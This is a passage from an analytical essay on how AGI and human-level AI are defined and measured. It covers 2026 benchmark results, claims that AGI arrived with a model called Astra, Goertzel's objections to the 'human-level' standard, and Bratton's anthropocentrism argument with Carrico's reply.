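Astra's 62.7% on the games and 20.8% on the projects are measured against different people, so the first being three times the second doesn't mean Astra is three times as general as it is employable. Astra loses marks on the games when it is less efficient than an ordinary member of the public, and it fails a project when its work is worse than an experienced professional's. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. A machine exactly as good as these freelancers should succeed on at least half of the projects, since a tie counts as a success. Both models are still below that, though Fable 5.2 is not far off.

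Differences between models are more informative. In the listed results, Astra does slightly better than Fable 5.2 on the games, but Fable 5.2 completes twice as many projects. The contrast is even larger for GPT-5, an older model. It scored 57% on the ten-domain test in *A Definition of AGI*, as Fortune (2026) reported, but Mazeika and colleagues found that it completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. So a model can have fairly broad abilities and still fail at almost all freelance work.

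Many of the failures had little to do with reasoning about unfamiliar problems. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the models of 2025, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. Newer models fail in subtler ways. In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model supposedly shown in the picture was a crude, untextured shape. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. The models could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes but could not transcribe music.

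Cost was less of an obstacle than in the games. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for most other models, both less than the median professional charged. For this kind of work, adding a cost condition to a definition would make little difference to the result.

An AI can be good at unfamiliar games without being good at office work, or the reverse, but the two abilities have been improving together. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, and Astra raised it to 62.7% in September. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026 and 41.3% in November. These gains came from broad models that each attempted all the projects, rather than from many specialized systems. This lends some support to the idea that the two abilities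 go together, but it is weak evidence because nearly every AI score is rising.

Scores on the games also depend on what counts as part of the system. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long interactions. With both changes, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. Zeng and colleagues went further with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, making it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Anyone who says that a model "can cope with new environments" therefore has to say whether these additions are part of the model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, thinks it may be unfair to take the tools away, since people also rely on notebooks and software.

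Neither benchmark is a definition of AGI or HLMI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", but its games cover only a small part of that, with fixed rules and definite goals. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that involves talking to the client, so a machine could score 100% and still be no use as a tutor or a project manager.

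### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Bauschard reports. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Huang's post also mentioned that the model was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

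Brockman had been more careful before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The nearest he came to a definition was a system that "can learn from you" and adapt to your needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in the model itself or on a scratchpad. This definition is based on generality and is rather undemanding, and Voss, who calls language models "read-only", would reject it.

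On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test and Wozniak's coffee test. The comparison revealed large gaps in the evidence. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. Most of the direct evidence came from newer benchmarks, such as OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use on which Astra scored 72.6%.

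The AGI Society also separated Astra from the rest of OpenAI's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger, unreleased model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Someone who counts what AI systems can do collectively may credit both models, but the proof does not show that Astra could have found it alone.

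Whether the two statements were true depends on the definition:

| Definition | Had AGI arrived with Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, but years earlier | Breadth was enough, and models had it by 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI" | Yes, but years earlier | ChatGPT already qualified |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Possibly | It must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and nobody had tested such a range |
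| ARC Prize | Not shown | Astra learned the games efficiently, which is far from "any skill" |
| OpenAI's charter | Not on this evidence | Astra matched professionals on about a fifth of the freelance projects |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | No | It requires every task, done better and more cheaply |

The claim that AGI arrived with Astra's release is strongest if AGI means "Competent AGI". Forrester accepts a similar definition and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Under the bet's terms, success at eight of the ten counts as strong evidence of generality. Toby Walsh raised a different objection, telling Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that the word "general" probably means there will never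 be a single test.

The charter's definition is the awkward one for Brockman because it is his own company's. It requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a higher standard than matching them, and two months after Astra's release the best published score for matching freelancers was still 41.3%. Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" avoids this difficulty because, as Bauschard observes, it is a historical claim that people can judge only in retrospect, like saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone.

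## Goertzel's arguments against "human-level"

Most of the definitions that people applied to Astra use humans as the standard, whether median adults, paid professionals or the whole workforce. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the name AGI, has objected to that standard for nearly twenty years. His arguments concern what AI researchers should aim for, what "human-level" and "general" mean, and how the field looks to outsiders.

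### Too low a goal

Goertzel (2007) said in a talk that humans are not very intelligent "in the scope of all possible minds". He considered "human-level AI" too modest a goal and thought researchers should aim much higher. In September 2026 he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

The argument starts from the premise that much better minds than ours are possible. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the software with which Goertzel hopes to build an AGI, describes humans as "merely so-so compared to other feasible physical systems" at achieving complex goals in complex environments. Goertzel told Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, that the ideal would be a machine that could achieve any computable goal in any computable environment. Humans fall far short of this ideal, which also underlies Legg and Hutter's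 measure.

Goertzel gives examples of how lopsided human abilities are. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe write that people are much cleverer in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions, and that most are better at seduction than at factoring large numbers. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel adds that we easily follow what Anna thinks Ben thinks about Clara, but struggle with the same kind of nesting in abstract mathematics. He attributes this to evolution, which shaped the brain for keeping a body alive, raising children and communicating.

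These examples show that people are specialised, but not that they rank low. Goertzel believes that every system with finite resources is specialised, so a machine that reasons well in 17 dimensions might be very bad at recognising faces. To show that humans rank low, he needs to show that a machine could feasibly match people at nearly everything and beat them at a great deal. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind, even for the environment we evolved in. This is plausible, since evolution keeps whatever works well enough to leave descendants.

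Even if the premise is true, the conclusion matters only to someone choosing a research goal. Someone deciding where to build a house needs to consider sea level, even if it is an arbitrary height to a geologist. Goertzel acknowledged to Chace that the human level is an important yardstick for economists and sociologists, though less so for mathematicians like himself. He also sees good reason to build some machines at about our level, because it should be easier to find them roles in human societies and to frame their ethics.

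Goertzel's own forecasts suggest another reason the human level matters. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AGI for 2029 and a far greater intelligence for 2045. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel says he expects a gap of only one to three years, because a human-level AGI would be better than its makers at programming AGI. If he is right, progress would speed up once machines surpass the people who do AI research. That threshold is not arbitrary, but it depends on the ability of good AI researchers rather than of humans in general.

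### A level without a scale

Goertzel also argued in the 2007 talk that "human level" was "kind of poorly defined" for a radically non-human intelligence, though he said he understood what "human-like" meant. A level implies a scale, and we have no agreed scale for comparing very different minds. As he notes in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, animal psychologists cannot settle whether cats or dogs are smarter.

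This argument and the argument about goals can both be right if some non-human minds can be compared with people and others can't. If none could be, it would be hard to see how humans could rank low on a shared scale. Suppose a typical person scores 100 at each of arithmetic, planning a journey and reading faces. A machine that scores a million, 90 and 40 has a much higher average, but whether it is more intelligent than the person depends on how much we care about each ability. A machine that scores a million, 120 and 100 is at least as good at all three, so it ranks higher however we weigh them.

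In 2023 Goertzel built this kind of comparison into a new term, "human-capable AGI", which means a general intelligence at least as good as people in every significant respect in which people are intelligent. He found "human-level AGI" confusing because computers are already far better than people at multiplying large numbers, solving equations and "writing mediocre poetry". By the time a machine matches people at everything else, it will be vastly superhuman at many things, so "human-level" will be a strange name for it.

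"Human-capable" is the better term for such a machine because it doesn't suggest that all of the machine's abilities will reach the same level at the same time. But the list of abilities still comes from people, and the term doesn't specify which people the machine must match. "Human-like" is also less clear than Goertzel thought in 2007, since a chatbot can talk like a person without thinking like one.

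The objection mostly does not apply to labour-based definitions. Nilsson asked whether a machine could do a job acceptably, and we can answer that for any kind of mind. Even if an intelligence were radically alien, we could still check whether it drove a bus safely. The argument counts against "human-level intelligence" as a description of a mind, but hardly at all against "human-level performance" on a list of tasks.

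### Why AGI was supposed to be a separate field

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), Goertzel's survey of AGI research, describes the field's subject as systems whose general intelligence would match that of people and might eventually exceed it. This description also uses people as the reference point, but Goertzel's fuller account of general intelligence is about flexibility. A generally intelligent system can handle problems quite different from those its creators anticipated, and can apply what it learned in one setting to another. A narrow system usually needs a human to reprogram or reconfigure it when its task changes even slightly.

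That year he also named the "core AGI hypothesis", which he repeats in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. It holds that creating and studying broad intelligences that generalise strongly is "qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. He gives "human-level or greater" as an example of sufficient breadth. The hypothesis is about research, and the meaning of "AGI" does not depend on it. If it is true, making ever better chess programs and translators will not lead to an AGI, and people who want one have good reason to hold their own conferences. If it is false, ordinary AI research may get there step by step.

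The 2014 survey adds that tests for a finished AGI may be fairly straightforward, but tests for partial progress are controversial. One possible reason is what Goertzel calls "cognitive synergy", in which mental processes such as logic and attention help each other when one gets stuck among too many possibilities. Goertzel and Monroe point out that ten processes may work very well together even though no five of them do. A half-finished AGI might then be able to do almost none of the jobs on Nilsson's list, so the fraction of jobs it could do would be a poor guide to how close researchers were to finishing it.

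Language models are evidence against the hypothesis. They began as programs for predicting text, and successive versions have handled a wider range of tasks and performed them better, including unfamiliar games and freelance work. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had achieved complex language processing with a system that relied entirely on abilities emerging from lower-level processes, as in a neural network. In 2023 he quoted the passage and admitted that part of it was no longer true.

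He defended the hypothesis by classifying language models as "closed-scope". In his view they are narrow AI, limited to tasks that people had already demonstrated on the internet when the model was trained, but this scope is so wide compared with any one person's knowledge that users don't notice its limits. This preserves the hypothesis but changes what "narrow" means. If a system that covers much of what is on the internet can still be narrow, breadth is no longer enough for generality, which then depends almost entirely on whether the system can go beyond its training data.

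### Ninety-five per cent of jobs

Goertzel uses this idea in an argument that bears directly on labour-based definitions. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that language models "with minor additions and tweaks" could take over about 95% of human jobs, but that he doubted they could lead to human-level AGI. The argument has five steps:

1. Most of what people do at work repeats something that people have already done and recorded on the internet.
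2. Language models are very good at matching a new request to the nearest things in that record.
3. They could therefore do most jobs.
4. An AGI must be able to go well beyond the record.
5. Language models cannot do this, because they lack fundamental creativity.

If these arguments are right, a machine could do nearly every job without being an AGI. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, makes a similar point about a collection of specialised systems, one for each job. Goertzel's claim is stronger because it concerns a single broad system that can do almost all the jobs.

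His main example is music. He says that a neural network trained only on music from before 1900 would never invent hip hop, grindcore or progressive jazz. If asked to combine West African rhythm with Western classical music, it might set a Bach fugue to a West African beat, but it would not arrive at the deeper fusion that produced jazz. Yet almost no work in the music industry requires that kind of invention. A company that wants background music for an advertisement or a video game can already get it from AI.

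Goertzel calls the 95% a "big hand wavy figure", and the evidence of the time did not support it. He thought AI could already do a tremendous majority of jobs and that people and institutions were holding it back. He mentions a system that took orders at some McDonald's drive-throughs until the company withdrew it for organisational reasons, and a chatbot in a Shanghai hospital that suggested diagnoses before patients saw the doctor. But the AI agents of October 2025 failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, often because they produced incomplete work or corrupted files, problems that have little to do with originality. Scores have risen steeply since then, which makes his figure more believable as a forecast than as a description of what AI could do at the time.

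The argument can work without the exact figure, as long as a machine could do nearly all jobs and still lack creativity. Such a machine would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires "most human professions". It would probably meet Zhang and colleagues' definition, which requires over 90% of tasks, if it outperformed the median paid worker and the jobs it could not do did not include too many of the tasks. It would fail both of Grace and colleagues' definitions, because composing and scientific research are also jobs. Goertzel's argument therefore applies only to labour-based definitions that do not cover all paid work, since a machine that could do all of it would need whatever creativity the last 5% of jobs require.

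### Does generality require invention?

The fourth step, that an AGI must go well beyond what people have already done, is easy to miss because Goertzel treats it as part of what "general" means. He told Chace that he thinks of AGI as a machine that can make inferences well beyond its training data. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later book on AGI, Wang and Goertzel include the ability to generalise to "fundamentally new areas" in their description of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also define AGI by generality, but for them it was enough that a model could take on a new task when a user described it.

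The premise also sets a standard that few people meet. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel argues that human intelligence is open-ended because the internet is full of tasks that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. This argument compares one model with all of humanity over a century. He also compares ChatGPT's verse with Allen Ginsberg's, and in the interview he doubts that today's kind of neural network will produce the next Jimi Hendrix or John Coltrane. Most people wouldn't reach that level either. If 95% of jobs need no fundamental creativity, most workers never show any at work, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

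Goertzel could reply that ordinary people are able to invent but seldom do. This may be true, but his music example cannot establish it. Many musicians created jazz while listening to one another, and audiences rewarded some experiments and ignored others. The fair comparison would be a large population of AI systems making music for each other over many years, not one network whose training ends with the music of 1900.

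### Mathematics in 2026

In 2023 Goertzel wrote that it felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers, the neural networks behind language models, would reach the human level at complex multi-step reasoning. By human level he meant the level of PhD research, a surprisingly high bar given that he considers the human level arbitrary. He reasoned that errors compound over a long argument. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being sound, an argument of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of being sound throughout, and one of 1,000 steps has almost none.

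Three years later, AI systems were doing research mathematics in bulk. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

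Errors need not compound if something catches them, and Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Goertzel cannot easily object that a model with a proof checker is no longer a language model, because his 2023 category included models that use outside tools, such as the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, as long as the language model is in charge. His prediction could still be right only if the systems of 2026 differ radically from transformers. In September he told Musser that he could do everything Astra did, only more slowly, but it would be much harder to say that about a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years.

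These results go beyond the training data in the ordinary sense, because nobody had written the proofs before. A new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers fits especially poorly with Goertzel's picture of matching a request to the nearest recorded answer. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI, one of which multiplies n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts widely believed that n log n was the best possible, according to a note by the mathematician David Harvey (2026), so the nearest thing in the record was an opinion that no such algorithm existed.

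Goertzel could still point out that solving a problem differs from inventing a kind of music. People had posed the mathematical problems, but nobody had asked for jazz to be invented. Alpöge also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until, in words Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematical version of the music example would be to train a model only on text written up to 1900 and see whether it created the theory of computation, which Turing and others founded in the 1930s.

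This reply fits what Goertzel has written elsewhere. Goertzel and Monroe favour the view that intelligence is essentially about changing oneself to understand the world in new ways and find new goals, rather than achieving goals one already has. *Generative AI vs. AGI* criticizes language models for taking their goals from users, whereas a person's goals grow out of that person's life. But requiring an AGI to find new goals and found new fields is much stronger than requiring it to go beyond its training data. AI's mathematical results in 2026 refute the claim that AI cannot meet the weaker requirement. They leave open whether it can meet the stronger one, which most professional mathematicians would also fail.

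Goertzel has a less promising reply in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a chapter in the first AGI book, where he and Pennachin list mathematical theorem-proving among the specialised skills of narrow AI. That was a fair description of programs that only proved theorems. Claude also writes software and completes freelance projects, so proving a theorem does not make it narrow.

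### The robot that goes to college

Despite his objections, Goertzel often uses the phrase "human-level AGI". In the 2007 talk he was pleased that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference now wanted to discuss "human level general intelligence". The phrase appears in the subtitle of *From here to AGI* (2014), his roadmap for building it, and in the title of his article with Adams and colleagues on measuring progress. Marcus reports that in 2023 Goertzel and Legg both approved his definition of AGI, which uses human intelligence as its standard.

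Goertzel's own use of "human-level" is mostly consistent with his argument about goals. He and his colleagues call human-level general intelligence an "in-some-senses arbitrary waypoint" on the way to more general systems, and he can refer to that waypoint without treating it as the final goal. His use of the term is harder to reconcile with his argument that it is poorly defined for non-human minds. If he believes that, he should not apply it so freely to software that, by his own account, does not try to emulate the human mind in detail.

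Goertzel has also proposed a test based on human education, the robot college student test, in which a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and obtains a degree, according to Wikipedia's article on AGI. In his 2014 survey, he mentions a robot's graduation from elementary school or university as a fairly straightforward way to recognise human-level AGI.

This test has an advantage over a list of jobs as a test of generality. A student has to learn unfamiliar subjects over several years, so it measures learning as well as what the machine could do on its first day. The human setting is not a problem if passing is only one way to show general intelligence. A mind that understood ocean currents very well but could not follow a lecture would fail, yet Goertzel could still call it an AGI, because he distinguishes AGI from human-capable AGI.

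The test conflicts with Goertzel's argument about jobs. An ordinary degree does not require a student to invent anything like jazz. Students mostly learn what others have discovered and apply it to exercises that resemble earlier ones, which he thinks language models do well. A language model with a suitable robot body might therefore graduate without the creativity he considers essential. He would then have to count it as a human-level AGI or admit that his test was too easy.

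### A name that did its job

Goertzel's case for the name "AGI" is largely about the field's public image. He wrote in his 2011 post about the term that terminology is "ultimately a pretty boring issue" that makes more difference in practice than it should. He told Muehlhauser that "AGI" lacked the pizazz of a name like "Artificial Life". In the AI Podcast Clips interview, he said he much preferred Joscha Bach's "synthetic intelligence", because "artificial" suggests a tool and not every AGI will be one. But that name never caught on, whereas "AGI" was easy for technical people to understand and served what he called a sociological function.

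That function was to make an unfashionable ambition respectable. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He and Bruce Klein, who helped him raise funds, struggled to find investors, so they decided to raise the profile of AGI as a whole first and organised the 2006 workshop. Researchers also worried about their reputations. Goertzel told the Future of Life Institute that working on AGI had been "kind of career suicide", and that people joked about its initials, which Americans know from their tax returns as "adjusted gross income".

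This is a good reason to have given the field a name, but a weak reason to prefer "general" to "human-level", because the older label soon became respectable too. Goertzel recalled in the same interview that in the early 2000s one could not hold a session on human-level thinking machines at a normal AI conference. But in his 2007 talk he mentioned several workshops on "human level intelligence" at mainstream AI conferences in the previous few years. He had presented his own system in 2004 at an AAAI symposium with "human-level" in its title, a year before the AGI book came out.

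## Bratton and the anthropocentrism objection

Goertzel objects to "human-level" mainly as a goal for researchers. Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, worries more that the human standard makes people overlook intelligence in machines. He has argued since at least 2015 that people will miss much of it if they look for a copy of themselves. He made this argument against the Turing test, and it does not apply easily to definitions based on jobs.

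### Four steps, one of them doubtful

Set out as premises, the anthropocentrism objection runs as follows:

1. "Human-level" language sets the threshold for advanced machine intelligence by reference to humans.
2. The human mind is only one of many possible kinds of mind.
3. The threshold therefore tracks how closely a machine resembles us, not how much it can do.
4. People who rely on it will therefore overlook or misjudge machine intelligence that is unlike ours.

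The first step is true almost by definition. The second is easy to accept, because crows and octopuses solve problems with brains organised very differently from ours. Goertzel's argument that the human level is arbitrary starts from a similar point. But the third step does not follow from the other two. James Watt defined horsepower by reference to horses, which are only one of many things that can pull a load. An engine doesn't have to resemble a horse to be rated at 100 horsepower, as long as it does about as much work per second as 100 horses.

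The objection doesn't apply to horsepower because engineers can measure power without mentioning horses. Intelligence has no comparable unit, so anyone testing whether a machine is human-level has to choose some things that humans do and see how the machine compares. Such a test can reward resemblance to humans either by requiring the machine to behave as people do, or by letting it work in any way but counting only the things that people do. The objection is much stronger against tests that require humanlike behaviour, which were Bratton's original target.

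The fourth step covers two opposite errors. People may overlook a capable machine because it seems strange, or give a machine too much credit because it seems familiar. Bratton's example of the second error is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Humans evolved to attribute intentions to anything that talks well, and Bratton thinks this can lead them to unnecessary conclusions.

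### Passing as human

Bratton made his case in *Outing A.I.*, a 2015 essay in the *New York Times*. He notes that Turing adapted his test from a parlour game in which a man and a woman, both hidden, answer written questions, and each tries to convince a third player that they are the woman. Turing replaced one of the hidden players with a computer, so on a literal reading the machine has to pass as a woman, not just as a human.

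Whether somebody passes depends partly on the audience, who already sort people by conventional cues such as those of race and sex. Bratton concludes that passing may reveal more about the audience than about the performer. Unlike the ability to lift 50 kilograms, a program's ability to pass can vary with the audience, so the same program might fool people who had never used a chatbot and fail with people who use one every day.

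Bratton identifies the logical mistake behind the Turing test's influence in *After Alignment*, a 2023 lecture published by Antikythera, the research programme he directs. Turing offered passing the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but people came to treat it as a necessary one, so that any machine that failed could not be intelligent. This is like concluding that somebody without a driving licence cannot drive. Turing did not make this mistake, since he granted in his 1950 paper that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

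Bratton adds that the machine has to imitate "how humans think that humans think" rather than how they actually think, and people are often wrong about that. Most of us recognise a friend's face at once but have no idea how we do it. In *Outing Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on the same subject, Bratton (2015) calls the standard "a false norm of exemplary human intelligence". The word "exemplary" implies that people are comparing machines with humanity at its best, a fault that Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" and Zhang and colleagues' median worker avoid.

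Bratton concedes in the newspaper essay that serious AI researchers no longer treat the Turing test as an objective criterion of success. He thinks it survives mainly in popular culture.

### What the demand costs

Bratton blames the test's legacy for some fruitless older AI research, in which people tried to recreate human minds from whatever parts they had. But two of the field's most productive ideas also involved copying humans in some way. Artificial neural networks began as rough imitations of brain cells, and language models learn by predicting what people wrote.

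Bratton's warning about safety is more convincing. A powerful system might do terrible harm without any malice, for instance by carrying a well-meant instruction to a catastrophic extreme. People who recognise AI by its human qualities, or who assume that it is preoccupied with humans, are poorly prepared to foresee such harm. In a passage quoted in Dale Carrico's critical reply, *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, Bratton complains that films, games and books have taught the public to look out for anger, jealousy and pride. A program that could design a deadly virus but do nothing else would fail the Turing test and could do almost none of the jobs on Nilsson's list. A government that waited for "human-level AI" before acting would therefore not act on this program, despite the danger.

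Bratton also thinks that people lose knowledge by protecting a flattering picture of themselves. He compares the arrival of machine intelligence to Copernican astronomy, which hurt human pride but gave people a truer idea of their place in the universe. Turing made the same comparison in 1950, when he answered the theological objection to thinking machines.

### The bulldozer and the dog

Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at Berkeley, wrote his reply within days of the newspaper essay, and a version appeared in the online review of the journal *boundary 2*. He accepts that anthropocentrism has done great harm to animals such as great apes and to the many people dismissed as unintelligent. But he thinks Bratton does not take the objection far enough. If it is a mistake to attribute malevolence to software, Carrico asks, why is it not equally a mistake to attribute indifference, or any intelligence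 at all?

He imagines a bulldozer whose driver has passed out, rolling off a building site into a crowded street. The bulldozer is dangerous, but crediting it with a mind would not help anyone understand the danger. He also thinks that talk of alien intelligence lets the people responsible escape blame. In his view, bankers, auditors and regulators caused the financial crash of 2008, not the trading programs they used. The people who code, build and deploy an "autonomous" weapon should likewise answer for what it does.

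The comparison with the bulldozer fails for many AI systems. An empty bulldozer keeps going in the direction it was pointing. A chess program responds to moves its programmers never considered, and the best way to predict what it will do is to assume it is trying to win. Anyone who refuses to use words like "intelligent" for such a program needs another way to distinguish it from the bulldozer.

Calling something intelligent also doesn't excuse its owner. A guard dog is intelligent, but its owner is still responsible if it bites the postman, and more responsible if the owner knows the dog is clever enough to open the gate. Carrico is right that institutions like to hide behind their software, but they can do so whether or not they call it intelligent. In *Agent networks*, a consultant's commentary on Bratton's recent work, Neely (2026) agrees that output need not depend on whether a person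 or a machine fills a role, but insists that a named person must own the whole system.

Carrico's question about where to draw the line is harder to answer. Bratton counted Apple's Siri and Amazon's recommendation engine as AI that had already arrived, and Carrico accuses him of declaring victory by lowering the standard. If likeness to humans doesn't count, Bratton needs another way to distinguish an intelligent system from a desk lamp. In the 2023 lecture he suggests that modelling and solving problems is a good shorthand for intelligence. This rules out the lamp, but without a measure of how many problems a system can solve, or how hard they are, it gives little basis for deciding whether Siri belongs in the same category as a system that can prove theorems. Legg and Hutter's formula provides such a measure, but nobody can calculate it.

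Carrico wrote of generations of failure to build AI, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that part of his case out of date. His point about responsibility does not depend on it and, if anything, more capable software gives institutions a better excuse for avoiding responsibility.

Carrico also disputes Bratton's suggestion that environmental destruction comes from a tradition of seeing the world as made for human needs. He thinks that people who regard the Earth as a gift might look after it, and he blames the destruction on the fantasy that a finite world can satisfy infinite desires. Whoever is right, one can measure machines against people without believing that the world exists for people.

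### A deeper likeness

Bratton argues that machines need not resemble us, but he also stresses how much they do. In the Antikythera lecture he rejects "shallow" anthropomorphism, which expects AI to think as people imagine they think. But he accepts a deeper correspondence between machines and the brains of humans and other animals, one that people cannot notice by introspection. His main example is prediction. A language model repeatedly predicts what comes next, and he thinks biological neurons do something comparable. He also mentions research on how AI systems find edges in images, which pointed researchers towards a mechanism in the human brain, not yet identified, that does roughly the same thing.

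He calls this deeper correspondence "biomorphism" and suggests "a different AGI, an artificial generic intelligence". The Berggruen Institute's event summary, *"After Alignment" Lecture by Benjamin Bratton*, lists the shift from AGI to artificial generic intelligence among the event's themes.

A general intelligence can handle many kinds of problems, while Bratton's "generic" intelligence works by a process that brains and machines share. A tiny neural network that only predicted the next heartbeat on a hospital monitor might use that process, but it would be as narrow as Deep Blue. Conversely, Legg and Hutter's AIXI is as general as an agent can be, but no brain could work the way it does.

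If Bratton is right about this likeness, the second step of the objection is slightly weaker. The human mind is still one kind among many, but it is less unusual if brains and predictive machines use the same process. Bratton can reply that he wants people to discover such likenesses rather than demand them in advance.

### Operas

Bratton returned to the subject in 2024 with *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, published in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. He sorts Western reactions to AI into psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He suggests that people are grieving for the belief that intelligence belongs only to humans.

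Bratton's remarks on denial are the most relevant to the human standard. Some critics argue that AI cannot really be intelligent because it has no body, or because it cannot write a great opera. Bratton calls this a "populist variation of the Turing Test" because the critic judges how unintelligent a machine is by its obvious differences from a person. He adds that most of these critics could not write a great opera either, yet they probably consider themselves intelligent.

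This is a good answer to anyone who treats opera as a requirement for intelligence. It also applies to Goertzel's remark about Jimi Hendrix. But it doesn't answer someone who claims only that machines can't do everything people can, since a few people do write great operas.

The grief framework proves little, because a painful conclusion can still be false, and Bratton grants that each stage contains some wisdom. The comparison with Copernicus is also a weaker objection to human measures than he seems to think. Astronomers stopped believing long ago that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, but they still measure distances within the solar system in multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

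Bratton is equally suspicious of "human-centred AI" and of attempts to align AI with human values. Both concern how people should steer AI, which is a separate question from how they should recognise it. Someone could agree that humans are a poor standard of intelligence and still want machines to serve human interests.

### Many minds instead of one

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) raise a different difficulty for "human-level". They write that it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already a property of groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who helped run a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the wider economy. They consider the system functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

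This is a problem for the first step of the objection, because "human-level" might refer to one person, to a company or to everybody alive. A machine could match any single engineer and still be unable to design an airliner, which takes thousands of people. The survey definitions mostly avoid the ambiguity by comparing machines with individual workers, but a machine could meet them without matching a whole organisation.

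Evans and colleagues expect powerful AI to come from many interacting agents, and they think something similar already happens inside single models. They cite an earlier study of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B that two of them worked on. The text these models write while working on a problem resembles a debate between people with different views who question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the conversational behaviour also increased in base models that researchers rewarded only for accurate reasoning. The researchers also deliberately prompted and amplified the debates, and concluded that the debates explained the models' advantage on hard problems.

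The study supports the claim that these models benefit from arguing with themselves. It is weaker evidence that reasoning is social by nature, because the models had already learned from human writing, much of it argument, and may have picked up a human habit that happened to work.

Bratton's current position is also in some tension with what he said in 2023, when he dismissed "sociomorphism", the idea that AI is or should be a reflection of human society, as an extension of anthropomorphism. He and his co-authors now want AI agents to have digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies, and recommend that designers draw on a century of research on human teams. Perhaps such institutions suit any large population of agents that has to cooperate, but they may suit only people, and it is hard to tell which. Bratton had raised the same difficulty about intelligence.

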